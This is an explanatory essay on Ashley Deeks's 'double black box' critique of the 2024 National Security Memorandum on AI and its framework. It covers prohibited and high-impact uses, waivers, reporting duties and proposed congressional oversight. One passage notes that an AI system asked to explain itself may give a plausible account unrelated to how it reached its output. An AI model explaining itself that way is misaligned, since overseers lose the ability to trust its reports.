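# Ashley Deeks on the 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI and Executive Self-Regulation

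## Before October 2024: secret AI and the weakness of existing checks

On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), an order on how US defence, intelligence and other national security agencies should adopt artificial intelligence. A companion document, the "Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security" (the 2024 framework), set out the detailed rules. NSM-25 was a large experiment in executive self-regulation, meaning rules that the president or agencies impose on the executive branch and can themselves change, waive or withdraw. President Donald Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, praised the content of the rules but objected that they made the agencies answer to no one outside the executive branch. Her criticism raises the question of whether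 such rules can substitute for external oversight, meaning review by bodies the president does not direct, chiefly Congress and the courts.

Deeks spent ten years in the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser, according to the Miller Center's page on her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. In 2021–22 she was a White House associate counsel and deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for coordinating security policy. The book came out after NSM-25, but she had already presented its argument as work in progress in a talk at the University of Virginia School of Law.

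### The double black box

The argument joins two familiar complaints, one about secrecy and the other about machine learning. Governments hide intelligence and military technology from adversaries and so, unavoidably, from their own citizens. Officials also see only part of what is hidden. A Justice Department lawyer with clearance for a case about nuclear secrets will know nothing of a counter-terrorism operation elsewhere. Machine learning is hard to inspect because the system derives its own rules from data. In the talk, Deeks used the example of software that learns to spot lung cancer from 500 images with the disease and 500 without. It can outperform doctors, although nobody can say exactly which features it relies on. When secret operations use such systems, the result is what Deeks calls the double black box, in which outsiders cannot see the decision and the people making it cannot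 fully see how the machine contributed.

Deeks measures the damage against four "public law values": legality, competence, accountability and the duty to give reasons. She chose values that concern how a government acts rather than what it should do. In Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja's *The Double Black Box* (2025), a podcast interview about the book, she explained that she did so because people who disagree about whether to build a given tool might still agree on these values.

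Deeks's Just Security essay *The Double Black Box* notes that the Defense Department already uses computer vision to search thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and, ultimately, possible targets. Such a tool could pick out a man on a road, and an officer who trusts it could order a strike.

To decide whether the strike was legal, a government lawyer would want to know what data the tool learned from, since some of it might have come from surveillance conducted without a required warrant. If a contractor trained the system, the data's origin is even harder to trace. The lawyer would also want to know which features of the footage led the tool to the man, and whether the relevant treaty or statute assumes that a human will make this judgment. In *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from the book, Deeks asks readers to imagine that the lawyers who reviewed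 the bin Laden raid also had to account for the use of AI in the identification.

The question of competence is whether the tool was good enough for this job and whether anyone in the chain of command could tell. Deeks cites the staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that Congress created. The staff interviewed officials at several levels of seniority, and many admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. Secrecy makes this worse because fewer people could catch a mistake before the strike.

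If a drone strike kills a farmer by mistake, somebody should answer for it. Even without AI, outsiders often cannot tell whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried out a particular strike. AI adds a second uncertainty, because the fault may lie with the people who chose the data, the company that built the model, the office that bought it or the officer who relied on it. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability".

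The last value is the duty to give reasons. Deeks had argued in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2019) that officials make better decisions and stay closer to their limits when they must justify themselves, even if only to other people with clearances. An officer who can report only that the system flagged the man has not given much of a reason. Asking the system to explain itself may not help, because it can produce a plausible account that has little to do with how it reached its output.

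Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who conducted the interview, objected that people are black boxes too. He argued that they rationalise, often without knowing it, and that a military lawyer might reasonably prefer a system that engineers can train and test to a tired human analyst. Deeks agreed with much of this, and called it reasonable for the US government to argue that autonomous weapons might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. But she doubted that anyone could question a machine as well as a committee can question a cabinet secretary, whom it can keep asking until the answers make sense.

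She also described an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues, who asked 52 programmers to write software that would enforce a speed limit using real driving data. One group was told to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a set of detailed specifications. The groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers, because the programmers had to settle questions the law leaves open, such as whether three seconds of speeding counts. The experiment does not fully answer the objection, since it tested rules that people wrote by hand and Rozenshtein had in mind systems that learn from examples. But someone still has to make the same choices when deciding which examples count as lawful.

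Deeks's argument depends less on AI staying opaque than the metaphor suggests. She thinks the opacity will persist for a while, and that good explanations will be even harder to produce as systems become more capable. But she also holds that many of her concerns would survive if research made the inner box less opaque. The outer box of secrecy would remain, and overseers cannot check a targeting tool they don't know exists, even if it is perfectly intelligible.

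### Congress, courts and agency lawyers

Deeks starts with Congress because it has the strongest tools. It controls spending, writes statutes, holds hearings and can block nominees. In the 1970s, the Senate's Church Committee conducted a long investigation of serious abuses by the intelligence agencies, and Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which regulates surveillance for intelligence purposes. So the weakness she describes is mostly that Congress lacks information and the will to act.

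Committees learn about secret programmes largely from the agencies that run them, which sometimes withhold information. Members have few staff with technical training, and Deeks judged Congress as a body "woefully undereducated about AI" at least until mid-2023. Drawing on the book, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, adds in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025) that legislators may not learn that AI contributed to a weapon's failure or to a key intelligence report, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. In the drone case, a committee might hear that a strike had gone wrong but not think to ask whether the software contributed.

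Speed also makes oversight difficult. Deeks's main case study is autonomous cyber tools, which could exchange attacks with a foreign state's tools and start an armed conflict before any person, let alone Congress, had decided to enter one. Members of Congress also may not want to interfere, because both parties see AI as central to competition with China. Deeks conceded to Rozenshtein and colleagues that Congress might choose not to act if China were pulling ahead.

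She expects less of the courts. Judges can act only when somebody brings a case, and people harmed by secret programmes often cannot learn enough to bring one. When a case does arrive, judges tend to defer to the executive on security matters, and few of them understand the technology. The partial exception is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and rules on government applications for surveillance. Its judges could ask how an AI tool contributed to a claim of probable cause.

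But that court also depends on what officials tell it. In a case not involving AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how some National Security Agency surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court. Deeks predicts that neural networks will make such errors common. Patel doubts that the court would demand details of training data and error rates unless Congress required them. She also points out that no judge approves individual targets under the Section 702 programme, which covered nearly 300,000 people abroad in 2024.

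Deeks sees two smaller ways judges could have some influence, though neither would do much for the man on the road. Courts hearing ordinary cases, such as those over disability benefits, might refuse to accept "I don't know" as an explanation of what an algorithm did, which would push developers towards systems they can explain. A public ruling on facial recognition might also make agencies reconsider what they do in secret.

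The remaining check is the executive's own lawyers, whom Deeks takes more seriously than many outsiders do. They see classified programmes before anything happens, and lawyers from different departments argue with one another, which in her experience improves the result. AI weakens this check. Lawyers cannot easily see what data or factors drive a system. Engineers, who may have no legal training, make choices with legal consequences when they decide which outcomes a model should favour. Agencies also buy many tools from private companies, so a lawyer may first see a system after the purchase and be left, as Deeks put it, "on cleanup duty".

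Deeks also suspects that influence will move towards the agencies that use AI most, such as the Defense Department and the CIA, and away from State, Justice and the Treasury, whose objections have often slowed the others down. Rozenshtein was not convinced, because those three departments also do analytical work that AI could help with, and Deeks acknowledged that she had no direct evidence. The point about lawyers' access to data seems much stronger than this one.

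Unlike Congress and the courts, agency lawyers work for the president. They can warn and object, but the officials they advise can overrule them. Yet Patel quotes Deeks as calling the executive itself "the only actor that has imposed substantive rules" on national security AI as of the book's writing.

### What a presidential memorandum can do

A national security memorandum is a written order from the president to the heads of departments and agencies. Presidents have issued such directives under various names since the National Security Act of 1947 (Galvin, *Overlooked Orders*, 2024). They have used them well beyond defence. Ronald Reagan used one in 1986 to support the machine tool industry, and Joe Biden used one in 2022 against seafood caught with forced labour.

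Scholars disagree about the legal basis for commanding agencies in this way. The "unitary executive" theory holds that the Constitution gives the president control over everything the executive branch does. Before she joined the Supreme Court, Elena Kagan argued that when Congress gives a power to an agency head, it usually means to let the president direct its use. The law professor Kevin Stack replied that the president may direct the use of that power only where the statute names the president. Galvin concludes that national security directives have a firm legal basis under the first two theories and that even Stack's leaves some room for them. An agency head who received NSM-25 therefore had little reason to doubt its legal force.

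The Justice Department advised in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) that a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order and stays in force after a change of president until a president acts on it. A president can issue or end one without a vote in Congress. Days before Trump's return to office, Zach Shaw of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out in *The National Security Memo on AI* (2025) that a new president could even tell agency heads informally to stop carrying out parts of NSM-25 before issuing any formal document.

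Congress can make a directive's content permanent by passing it as a statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). It can also change the law a directive rests on or refuse to fund it. But Congress may be unable to repeal a directive when the president relies on powers that come directly from the Constitution. Congress also has to know about a directive before it can respond, and presidents classify many of them and do not consistently send them to Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *National Security and LGBTQI+ Rights*. Biden published NSM-25 but kept an annex secret.

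Private citizens have even less power to enforce the president's rules. Biden included a standard disclaimer in section 8(c) of the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, 2024), stating that the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A person whom an AI tool wrongly singled out might still sue under the Constitution or a statute, but could not sue over an agency's failure to run a test that the president's rules required.

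### The gap in the 2023 rules

NSM-25 originated in Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, to write rules for the government's own use of AI. Section 10.1(i) exempted national security systems, which are government information systems used for intelligence, military or similar functions, from those rules. For these systems, Section 4.8 directed the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy to oversee work among the departments and send the president a proposed memorandum within 270 days.

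On 28 March 2024, OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which required agencies to follow minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Most agencies also had to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and outsiders could read the inventories and complain. These requirements did not apply to AI in national security systems.

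Critics had objected while the rules were in draft. Two participants in a Senate forum on AI and national security argued, in Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, that the split would produce a separate and probably weaker set of rules for tools that directly affect people in the United States. Their examples included the FBI's facial recognition and the secret algorithms the Department of Homeland Security uses to pick out travellers for scrutiny. They wanted the same baseline everywhere, with narrow and public exceptions. Others told OMB that an agency might attach a trivial security purpose to an immigration or policing system to escape the rules.

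OMB replied in its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that federal law limits what an agency may label a national security system, and that such systems carry strict cybersecurity duties. Those duties protect the systems from intruders but don't address harm the systems might do to people. OMB's stronger point was that it had no choice. Biden's order excluded these systems, and Congress had made its own exemptions. The Advancing American AI Act, one of the statutes behind M-24-10, placed no requirements on the intelligence agencies and exempted the Defense Department from its inventory of AI uses.

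Congress was thus partly responsible for the gap in the rules, which weakens the assumption that legislators would have been stricter than the White House. Biden filled the gap about three months after the deadline for the proposal. The framework that accompanied the *National Security Memorandum on AI* covered every federal use of AI that M-24-10 did not, and a committee of deputies at the NSC would handle any changes to the framework.

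## October 2024: what the memorandum and its framework required

In section 2 of NSM-25, Biden set three aims for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to help build international rules for the technology. Much of the memorandum concerned matters such as visas for skilled workers, power for data centres and the testing of commercial models, but section 4.2 dealt with agencies' own use of AI. It listed what the framework had to contain and required the heads of the main security departments to issue matching guidance to their staff within 180 days.

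According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, NSM-25 mostly concerned the most advanced general-purpose models, while the framework applied to all kinds of AI. The White House could also amend the framework more easily than the memorandum.

### Which systems the rules covered

The rules applied to AI used as part of a national security system. The statutory definition, which NIST's *national security system* reproduces, covers intelligence and military systems and any system that is classified at all times. Routine business software such as payroll does not count merely because it supports a military mission. The intelligence agencies had to follow the rules, as did any other agency that used AI in such a system. Biden excluded the Executive Office of the President, which includes the NSC staff, from the rules.

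The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) required agencies to apply the rules to tools they bought or built, including those already in use. The rules did not cover basic research, trials of a vendor's product or controlled tests. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the framework deferred to an existing Defense Department policy, Directive 3000.09.

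### Prohibited uses

The framework barred agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do any of nine things. Two of the bans were close to absolute. Agencies could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum, and they could not "remove a human 'in the loop'" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

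The word "solely" limited other bans. An agency could not profile, target or track people "based solely on their exercise of rights protected under the Constitution", such as free speech. This did not cover tracking based on speech plus something else, and Patel noted in Just Security that agencies can typically find another factor. Agencies also could not infer someone's religion, race, sexual orientation or political identity solely from biometric data such as a face scan, but that ban did not apply if they combined the scan with other information.

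Agencies could not infer a person's emotional state from data about them "except for a lawful and justified reason". The framework gave the health of consenting government staff as an example and set no limit on what else might qualify. Two other bans applied only to unlawful conduct: suppressing free speech or access to a lawyer, and disadvantaging people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion.

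The remaining two entries only set conditions. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, provided that it had rigorously tested the system and that trained staff oversaw the estimates. It could circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output if it warned readers of this.

The reference to intent also narrowed the bans. If a system learned to single out members of one religion without any official wanting it to, the agency had arguably not broken the rule, and the problem was left to the safeguards against bias. But agency officials could not waive the bans, which made them firmer in that respect than the rest of the framework. Department heads could add prohibited uses for their own agencies, but removing one from the framework required the NSC deputies to act.

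### High-impact uses

High-impact AI was AI whose output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, rights, privacy or safety. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this definition. They also had to presume that a use was high-impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced any of these activities:

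- tracking or identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or law enforcement action
- classifying someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, where the label could affect their safety, liberty, job, immigration status or constitutional rights
- determining a person's immigration status
- developing or handling sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that could unintentionally become weapons
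- deploying malicious software that, without human oversight, could rewrite code in risky ways, spread or damage critical infrastructure
- producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone
- activities on the civilian list in M-24-10, if they took place in the United States, affected US persons (citizens and permanent residents) or concerned immigration

The civilian list had 28 entries, including facial recognition by police, social media monitoring and the use of physical force. Under the geographical limit, a tool that helped the military strike a foreigner abroad did not qualify through the entry on force. In Deeks's drone example, the tool that picked out the man on the road would probably have qualified anyway, because labelling him a threat could affect his safety.

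Agencies decided for themselves whether a use was high-impact. A civilian agency could also conclude that a listed use did not affect rights or safety, but OMB required its Chief AI Officer to document the reasons and report them within 30 days. The framework had no such requirement. A security agency that judged a tool not to be high-impact could leave it out of its inventory without explaining the decision to anyone outside the agency.

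AI that affected federal employees, service members and people with job offers formed a separate category with some extra protections. The category covered decisions such as hiring, promotion and medical diagnosis.

### Safeguards before and during use

Agencies had to begin following the minimum safeguards within 180 days, by 22 April 2025, three months after Biden left office. Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to write a risk and impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefit, possible failures, and whether it suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

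The assessment also had to cover the data. Deeks's imagined lawyer wanted to know where a targeting tool's training data came from. The framework required agencies to document the general provenance and quality of the data behind commercial models "to the extent practicable". An agency that could not see a vendor's data had to obtain a sufficient description of it. A separate provision gave departments 270 days to update their data policies, including those for models trained on information that later proved inaccurate or improperly obtained.

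The agency then had to test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have it evaluated by someone who had not helped develop it. The agency also had to look for unlawful discrimination and harmful bias, including large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Operators needed training in the system's limits and the danger of relying on it too much, and the agency had to make clear who was accountable for decisions based on the system's output. Once the system was running, the agency had to keep monitoring and testing it, review it periodically, address new risks and give staff a way to report problems.

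These steps closely followed M-24-10, with looser wording in places. Civilian agencies had to obtain an independent evaluation, without the framework's exception for practicability. They had to review each system at least once a year, while security agencies had to do so "at appropriate intervals". Civilian agencies also had to stop using a system if they could not reduce its risks to an acceptable level. Under the framework, security agencies had to mitigate emerging risks "as appropriate".

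It also did not require a high-impact system to give reasons for individual outputs. Operators needed only "a general knowledge of how the AI system functions", so an agency could fully comply while using a tool whose recommendations nobody could explain.

Agencies had to train operators, developers, supervisors, privacy officials and the people who read AI-generated reports. They had to specify who assessed risks, create ways to hold staff accountable, and set up procedures for investigating misuse. They also had to update whistleblower protections so that staff could report concerns about harm to civil liberties, privacy or safety to oversight officials.

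### The internal overseers

Each agency had 60 days to appoint a Chief AI Officer if it did not already have one. The officer advised the agency's leaders, oversaw compliance and maintained the inventory, but also had to promote AI within the agency and remove barriers to its use. The framework listed the officer as a possible independent evaluator of any system the officer had not been directly involved in developing.

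An AI Governance Board of senior officials had to be in place by the same deadline. The Chief AI Officer or someone the officer chose would chair it, and its members had to include officials responsible for law, privacy and civil liberties, cybersecurity, budgets and the agency's main mission.

Privacy and civil liberties officials were more separate from the people promoting AI. They and other designated overseers reported directly to the agency's head or principal deputy. Their suggested tasks included reviewing incidents of misuse and making sure the agency could investigate complaints, including anonymous ones. Department heads had to give them enough information, training and money to do the work.

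NSM-25 created an AI National Security Coordination Group, made up of Chief AI Officers from 11 bodies including the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency. The Chief AI Officers of the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence co-chaired it. It was meant to harmonise agencies' policies on buying, approving and using AI. Biden gave it no role in approving particular uses, so an agency did not need clearance from any other agency to use a high-impact system.

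### How a waiver worked

A Chief AI Officer could waive one or more of the minimum safeguards for a specific AI application or component, but could not delegate that power. The officer first had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials", so the officer could bypass the privacy staff.

The officer then had to make a written determination, based on a risk assessment of that system in that setting. The three possible grounds were that following the safeguard might increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, might create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or might do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The second ground was the broadest, and civilian agencies could use it too.

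A waiver could last up to a year, and the officer could renew it any number of times. The officer had to report each waiver to the agency's leadership immediately, and to the department head and the national security adviser within three days, giving the scope, justification and evidence. The adviser had no stated power to veto the waiver. The officer had to reassess it if circumstances changed significantly, and could revoke it at any time.

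Each year, the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and other department heads had to tell the public only the total number of waivers and how many were still active. Civilian agencies had to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification.

Details of the waivers could also reach Congress through the annual reports that civil liberties and privacy officers already had to submit under a 2007 law. The framework told these officers to include every waiver, with its justification and evidence, subject to the protection of intelligence sources and methods. By law, the reports go to congressional committees, including both intelligence committees, and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch. A president could withdraw the instruction to include AI waivers, which came only from the framework, but could not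 cancel the reports themselves without a change in the law. The law's list of agencies omits the Energy and Commerce departments, both of which NSM-25 covered, although the board can add agencies to it.

### Who received which reports

The table sets out the reporting duties in the published texts. The secret annex to NSM-25 may have contained others.

| Report | Recipient | Did it leave the executive branch? |
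|---|---|---|
| Department guidance on AI, reviewed yearly | National security adviser, before issue | Public where feasible, with a possible classified annex |
| Categories a department added to the prohibited or high-impact lists | National security adviser | Public list, with a possible classified annex |
| Changes to high-impact uses and their safeguards | National security adviser | No |
| Yearly inventory of high-impact uses | Agency head and national security adviser | No |
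| Independent evaluation of a system | The agency's AI Governance Board | No |
| Notice of each waiver granted or revoked | Agency leadership, department head and national security adviser | No |
| Waiver details in the yearly civil liberties report | Agency head, oversight board and congressional committees | Yes; public where secrecy rules allow |
| Yearly waiver totals | The public | Yes, numbers only |
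| Yearly report on AI oversight activities | Agency head, at a minimum | Public where secrecy rules allow; to Congress where it forms part of the civil liberties report |
| Incidents of misuse | Agency leadership and Chief AI Officer; in some cases the defence secretary, intelligence director or national security adviser | No |
| Yearly progress reports on NSM-25, for at least five years | The president | No |
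| Coordination Group's yearly report, for at least five years | National security adviser | No |
| Agencies' AI safety test results, within 30 days | AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department | No |
| AI Safety Institute's findings on commercial models | The president and other agencies, yearly; feedback to the developer | Only the feedback to developers |
| Energy Department's yearly assessment of nuclear risks from AI | The president | No |
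| Plan for testing AI's chemical and biological risks | National security adviser | No |
| Recommendations on AI purchasing rules | The council that writes federal purchasing rules | No |

Only the civil liberties reports had to go to Congress. The inventory, which would have shown overseers what systems existed, went only to the White House.

### A watchlist tool under the rules

Suppose the National Counterterrorism Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, wanted an AI tool to recommend people for the terrorist watchlist. The tool would read intelligence reports and travel records, score each person and send the highest scores to an analyst. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes the list as the government's main effort to consolidate information on people who may pose a terrorist threat. The National Counterterrorism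 Center keeps a database that held about 2.5 million identities in October 2020, and it passes eligible nominations to the Terrorist Screening Center, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*. Adding someone to the list requires "reasonable suspicion" (Congressional Research Service, 2023).

The watchlist itself is unclassified, but a tool that searches intelligence for people to nominate would be part of a national security system, so the framework would apply. The framework would not prohibit such a tool in itself, but it would prohibit one that the center built to flag people solely for attending political protests. A tool that flagged people who had both attended protests and travelled to a particular country could fall outside that prohibition.

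The tool would be high-impact, because classifying people as suspected terrorists was on the list and being on the watchlist can affect whether someone may fly or enter the country. It would still be high-impact if the analyst made the final decision, as long as the scores significantly influenced the outcome. The same would apply whether or not the person was American, because this entry on the list had no geographical limit.

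Before using the tool, the center would have to show that the tool was likely to do better than existing methods. If the tool was trained on past nominations, the center would need to ask how many of those were mistakes, since the tool might repeat them. The center could test the tool on old cases and compare the rate of false matches across ethnic groups. Someone outside the development team would evaluate the results if practicable, and analysts would learn when not to trust a score. The analyst would still need reasonable suspicion for each nomination, but the framework did not require the tool to show which facts had produced the score.

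Now suppose that officials feared an imminent attack and the tests would take four months. The Chief AI Officer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence could waive the testing requirement for up to a year, on the ground that waiting would unacceptably impede critical operations. The national security adviser would learn of the waiver within three days. Congressional committees might not learn of it until the next annual civil liberties report, and the public would see the intelligence agencies' total number of waivers rise by one.

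The framework did not require anyone to notify the people the tool had flagged. If the same office had used AI to help it decide to withdraw a job offer, it would have had to notify the applicant, as far as other laws and policies allowed, and provide a way to appeal to a human where practicable.

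## Deeks's assessment and the outside checks she proposed

Just after Biden released NSM-25, Just Security published reactions from several experts, including Deeks. She gave the administration "significant credit for wrestling seriously" with the challenge that national security AI poses to democratic values. The memorandum did fairly well on three of her four public law values, namely legality, competence and accountability. Her complaints were mostly about the fourth, the duty to give reasons.

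On legality, Deeks pointed to the requirement that agencies use AI in line with US law, democratic values and international law. The White House also told the Justice Department to write guidance on the constitutional questions that arise when intelligence agencies buy and use AI. On competence, she approved of the plans to speed up purchasing, test systems thoroughly and share information about risks. She singled out an order for the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of how well AI models could generate offensive cyber operations.

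She also noted that NSM-25 listed "lack of accountability" among the risks agency heads had to manage. The memorandum used the term more narrowly than she did, to cover poor training, inadequate guidance and weak procedures for handling misuse. An agency could fix all of these and still answer to nobody outside the executive branch. Deeks welcomed both the memorandum's attention to whistleblowers and a study, due within 150 days, of whether the United States could develop and use AI jointly with close allies.

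### Two objections

Deeks argued that officials who work in secret should have to justify their decisions to people "somewhat removed from the fray". NSM-25 required several reports to the national security adviser or the president but none to Congress.

Deeks's first objection was right about the published memorandum, though the framework weakened it slightly by requiring civil liberties officers to include details of waivers in annual reports to congressional committees. But an agency that followed every safeguard had no waivers to report, so a committee might never hear of a high-impact system that complied with the rules. Patel, who commented alongside Deeks, was also unsure how much the reports would reveal. Earlier reports had often contained little detail, and agencies could read the exception for intelligence sources and methods broadly.

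Her second objection was that each agency would apply the high-impact rules on its own and could waive them, with no other department reviewing its decision. She wanted the NSC to lead an interagency review of high-impact operations, with a high bar for waiving that review. Deeks addressed her advice to "those developing" the framework, as if officials had not yet drafted it. But the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* confirms that the White House had released it with the memorandum.

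The published text proved her right, since agencies classified their own uses and their own Chief AI Officers granted the waivers. The national security adviser had to hold an interagency meeting at least once a year on how departments were applying the safeguards, but its purpose was to harmonise their written guidance, not to examine particular systems. The White House also required each agency to have a process for referring especially risky uses, including those that could harm US foreign policy interests, to its own senior leaders, who decided which uses might do such harm. The Defense Department could therefore approve a tool without asking the State Department, even if the tool might damage relations with an ally.

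The central review Deeks proposed would need a shorter list of uses. The high-impact category covered much routine police and immigration work as well as the most dangerous military tools, and the NSC staff could hardly have examined every use.

### Whether internal checks could be enough

Deeks wrote that the new internal bodies, either the AI Governance Boards or the group of Chief AI Officers, might "suffice" as places where officials had to justify their decisions to one another. She added that Congress and close allies should still try to find out how the agencies were carrying out the memorandum.

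There is a good case for relying on insiders. They have the clearances to see a programme before anyone uses it, and better access than a congressional committee to people who can test a model. They can also write rules quickly. Biden's officials finished theirs within a year of his order and could easily amend the framework. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and former White House official, wrote in Just Security that this flexibility was a strength because it let the rules keep up with the technology. He thought the documents went well beyond what the law required, but worried that the exceptions might be large. The same flexibility would also let later officials loosen the rules.

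Agencies also have their own reasons to be careful. Deeks told Rozenshtein and colleagues that the military does not want systems that turn against it, and that foreign governments might prefer well-tested American systems to Chinese ones. She observes in her book that nobody else had imposed substantive rules on national security AI.

We can't judge from that last point whether the rules were any good. Patel, reviewing the book in July 2025, wanted to know what Deeks thought of them. Her example was the Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining "appropriate", specifying who decides, or settling who is accountable for damage that violates the laws of war.

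Brianna Rosen, a former NSC official and another of the Just Security commentators, objected to intelligence agencies running the waiver process and grading their "own homework". She noted that there was no mandatory external oversight board and called whistleblower protections "hardly a substitute for proper oversight".

Patel cited evidence from the Department of Homeland Security, which already had the kind of offices the framework relied on, one for civil rights and civil liberties and another for privacy. By her account, these offices consistently failed to stop racial and religious profiling, surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs and intelligence reports on journalists, because they had weak powers and lacked support from the department's leaders. This is a more serious problem for the framework than any gap in its wording, because an agency could appoint every official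 on the list and get the same result.

Internal overseers can also be fired, so a lawyer on an AI Governance Board would have reason to hesitate before objecting. In February 2025 the Trump administration fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the aim was to avoid "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief", according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*.

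Patel proposed that Congress strengthen these offices through legislation. It could set minimum staffing levels, require staff who specialise in evaluating AI, tie the offices' budgets to the agency's AI spending and have overseers answer directly to congressional committees. She also considered splitting the Chief AI Officer's job so that the same person would not both promote and police AI, but feared that this might isolate the overseer from the agency's work.

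### Notice to Congress

Deeks's main proposal was a framework statute, a law that sets procedures for a type of executive action without deciding each case. In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action*, Deeks (2023) modeled it on the law governing covert action, meaning operations to influence events abroad in which the United States intends to hide its role. Congress developed that law over many years and several versions, after scandals including the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s.

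The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president, before authorising a covert action, to make a written "finding" that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president can record the decision at the time and complete the finding within 48 hours. The finding must name the agencies taking part, and it cannot authorise anything that breaks the Constitution or a statute.

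The president must normally report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit the report to the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each committee, but must tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and describe it in general terms. If the president gives no advance notice, the president must give the committees a full account "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Agencies must then keep the committees informed, including about significant failures, and the president must report significant changes. The law gives the committees no veto, but it bars agencies from spending money on a covert action without a finding.

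Deeks wanted a similar procedure for AI tools that carry a significant risk of loss of life, or that could seriously damage diplomatic or military relations if their existence leaked. Her examples were tools that could start an armed conflict, use force on their own, or lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people. Before an agency used one, the president would sign an "AI Determination" describing the tool and naming the agencies allowed to use it. The president would also have to conclude that its use was lawful and necessary for national security, and that the benefits outweighed the risks.

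The president would notify certain committees soon after signing. This is looser than the covert action law Deeks used as her model, since the agency might already be using the tool by then. She suggested that cabinet members could sign instead if presidential approval proved too slow. The covert action law bans operations *intended* to influence American politics or media, while her version could also ban AI uses that were highly likely to do so, such as a deepfake that is made for a foreign audience but spreads in the United States.

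An autonomous cyber tool that could strike back at a foreign network would clearly qualify. Under the 2024 framework, the department that owned it would have judged the risks itself and reported the tool to the national security adviser. Under the statute, the president would be personally responsible for approving it and Congress would know it existed. The watchlist tool described earlier might not qualify, because being on a watchlist can restrict someone's travel but does not lead directly to detention or prosecution. Deeks's list of covered tools would be short enough for senior officials to manage, but it would leave many tools that affect Americans to the executive's own rules.

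Patel favoured publicity for those tools. Agencies could release unclassified summaries of their high-impact inventories, or Congress could require them to. She pointed out that Congress had already required the executive to review important surveillance court opinions for release, and that the public had learned a good deal from the published versions about programmes once thought too secret to discuss.

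Rozenshtein also noted in the interview that a presidential signature and a hearing might reduce the secrecy around a tool but would not explain why it chose one target over another. Deeks agreed that the effect on the AI itself would be indirect at best. If committees regularly asked for a system's reasons, officials would have an incentive to buy systems that provided them. If a tool had led to the bombing of a village, Congress could also cut off its funding until it reached a set level of accuracy. The funding cutoff seems more promising, because an error rate is easier to test than an explanation.

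Patel's main objection was to using covert-action notice as the model. Such notice assumes separate, identifiable acts, but an AI system that supports battlefield command may run continuously. Congress would have to specify which decisions or incidents it wanted to hear about. Patel also asked whether legislators would need training data, simulations or case studies to judge such a system, and whether they and their staff could understand them.

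The interview came out nine days before the review and contains no reply to it. Deeks's 2023 design meets part of the objection, since the president would approve each tool rather than each of its actions, and committees would hear of significant failures and changes afterwards. But somebody would still have to define what counts as a significant change in software that its makers may retrain every few weeks. The covert action law offers a start. Its factors for deciding when a new step needs fresh notice include the risk of loss of life, the need for expanded authority and the likely diplomatic damage from a leak. These factors might not catch an update that made a targeting tool less accurate in a new region, so a law on AI would also need performance criteria.

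In her earlier Just Security essay, Deeks suggested addressing the need for expertise with a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, whose permanent staff could advise the rest of Congress. If legislators could not agree on a full framework statute, she wanted them at least to require reports on national security AI, as they already do for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence surveillance. In the interview, she admitted that her reliance on Congress might be less realistic than she would like.

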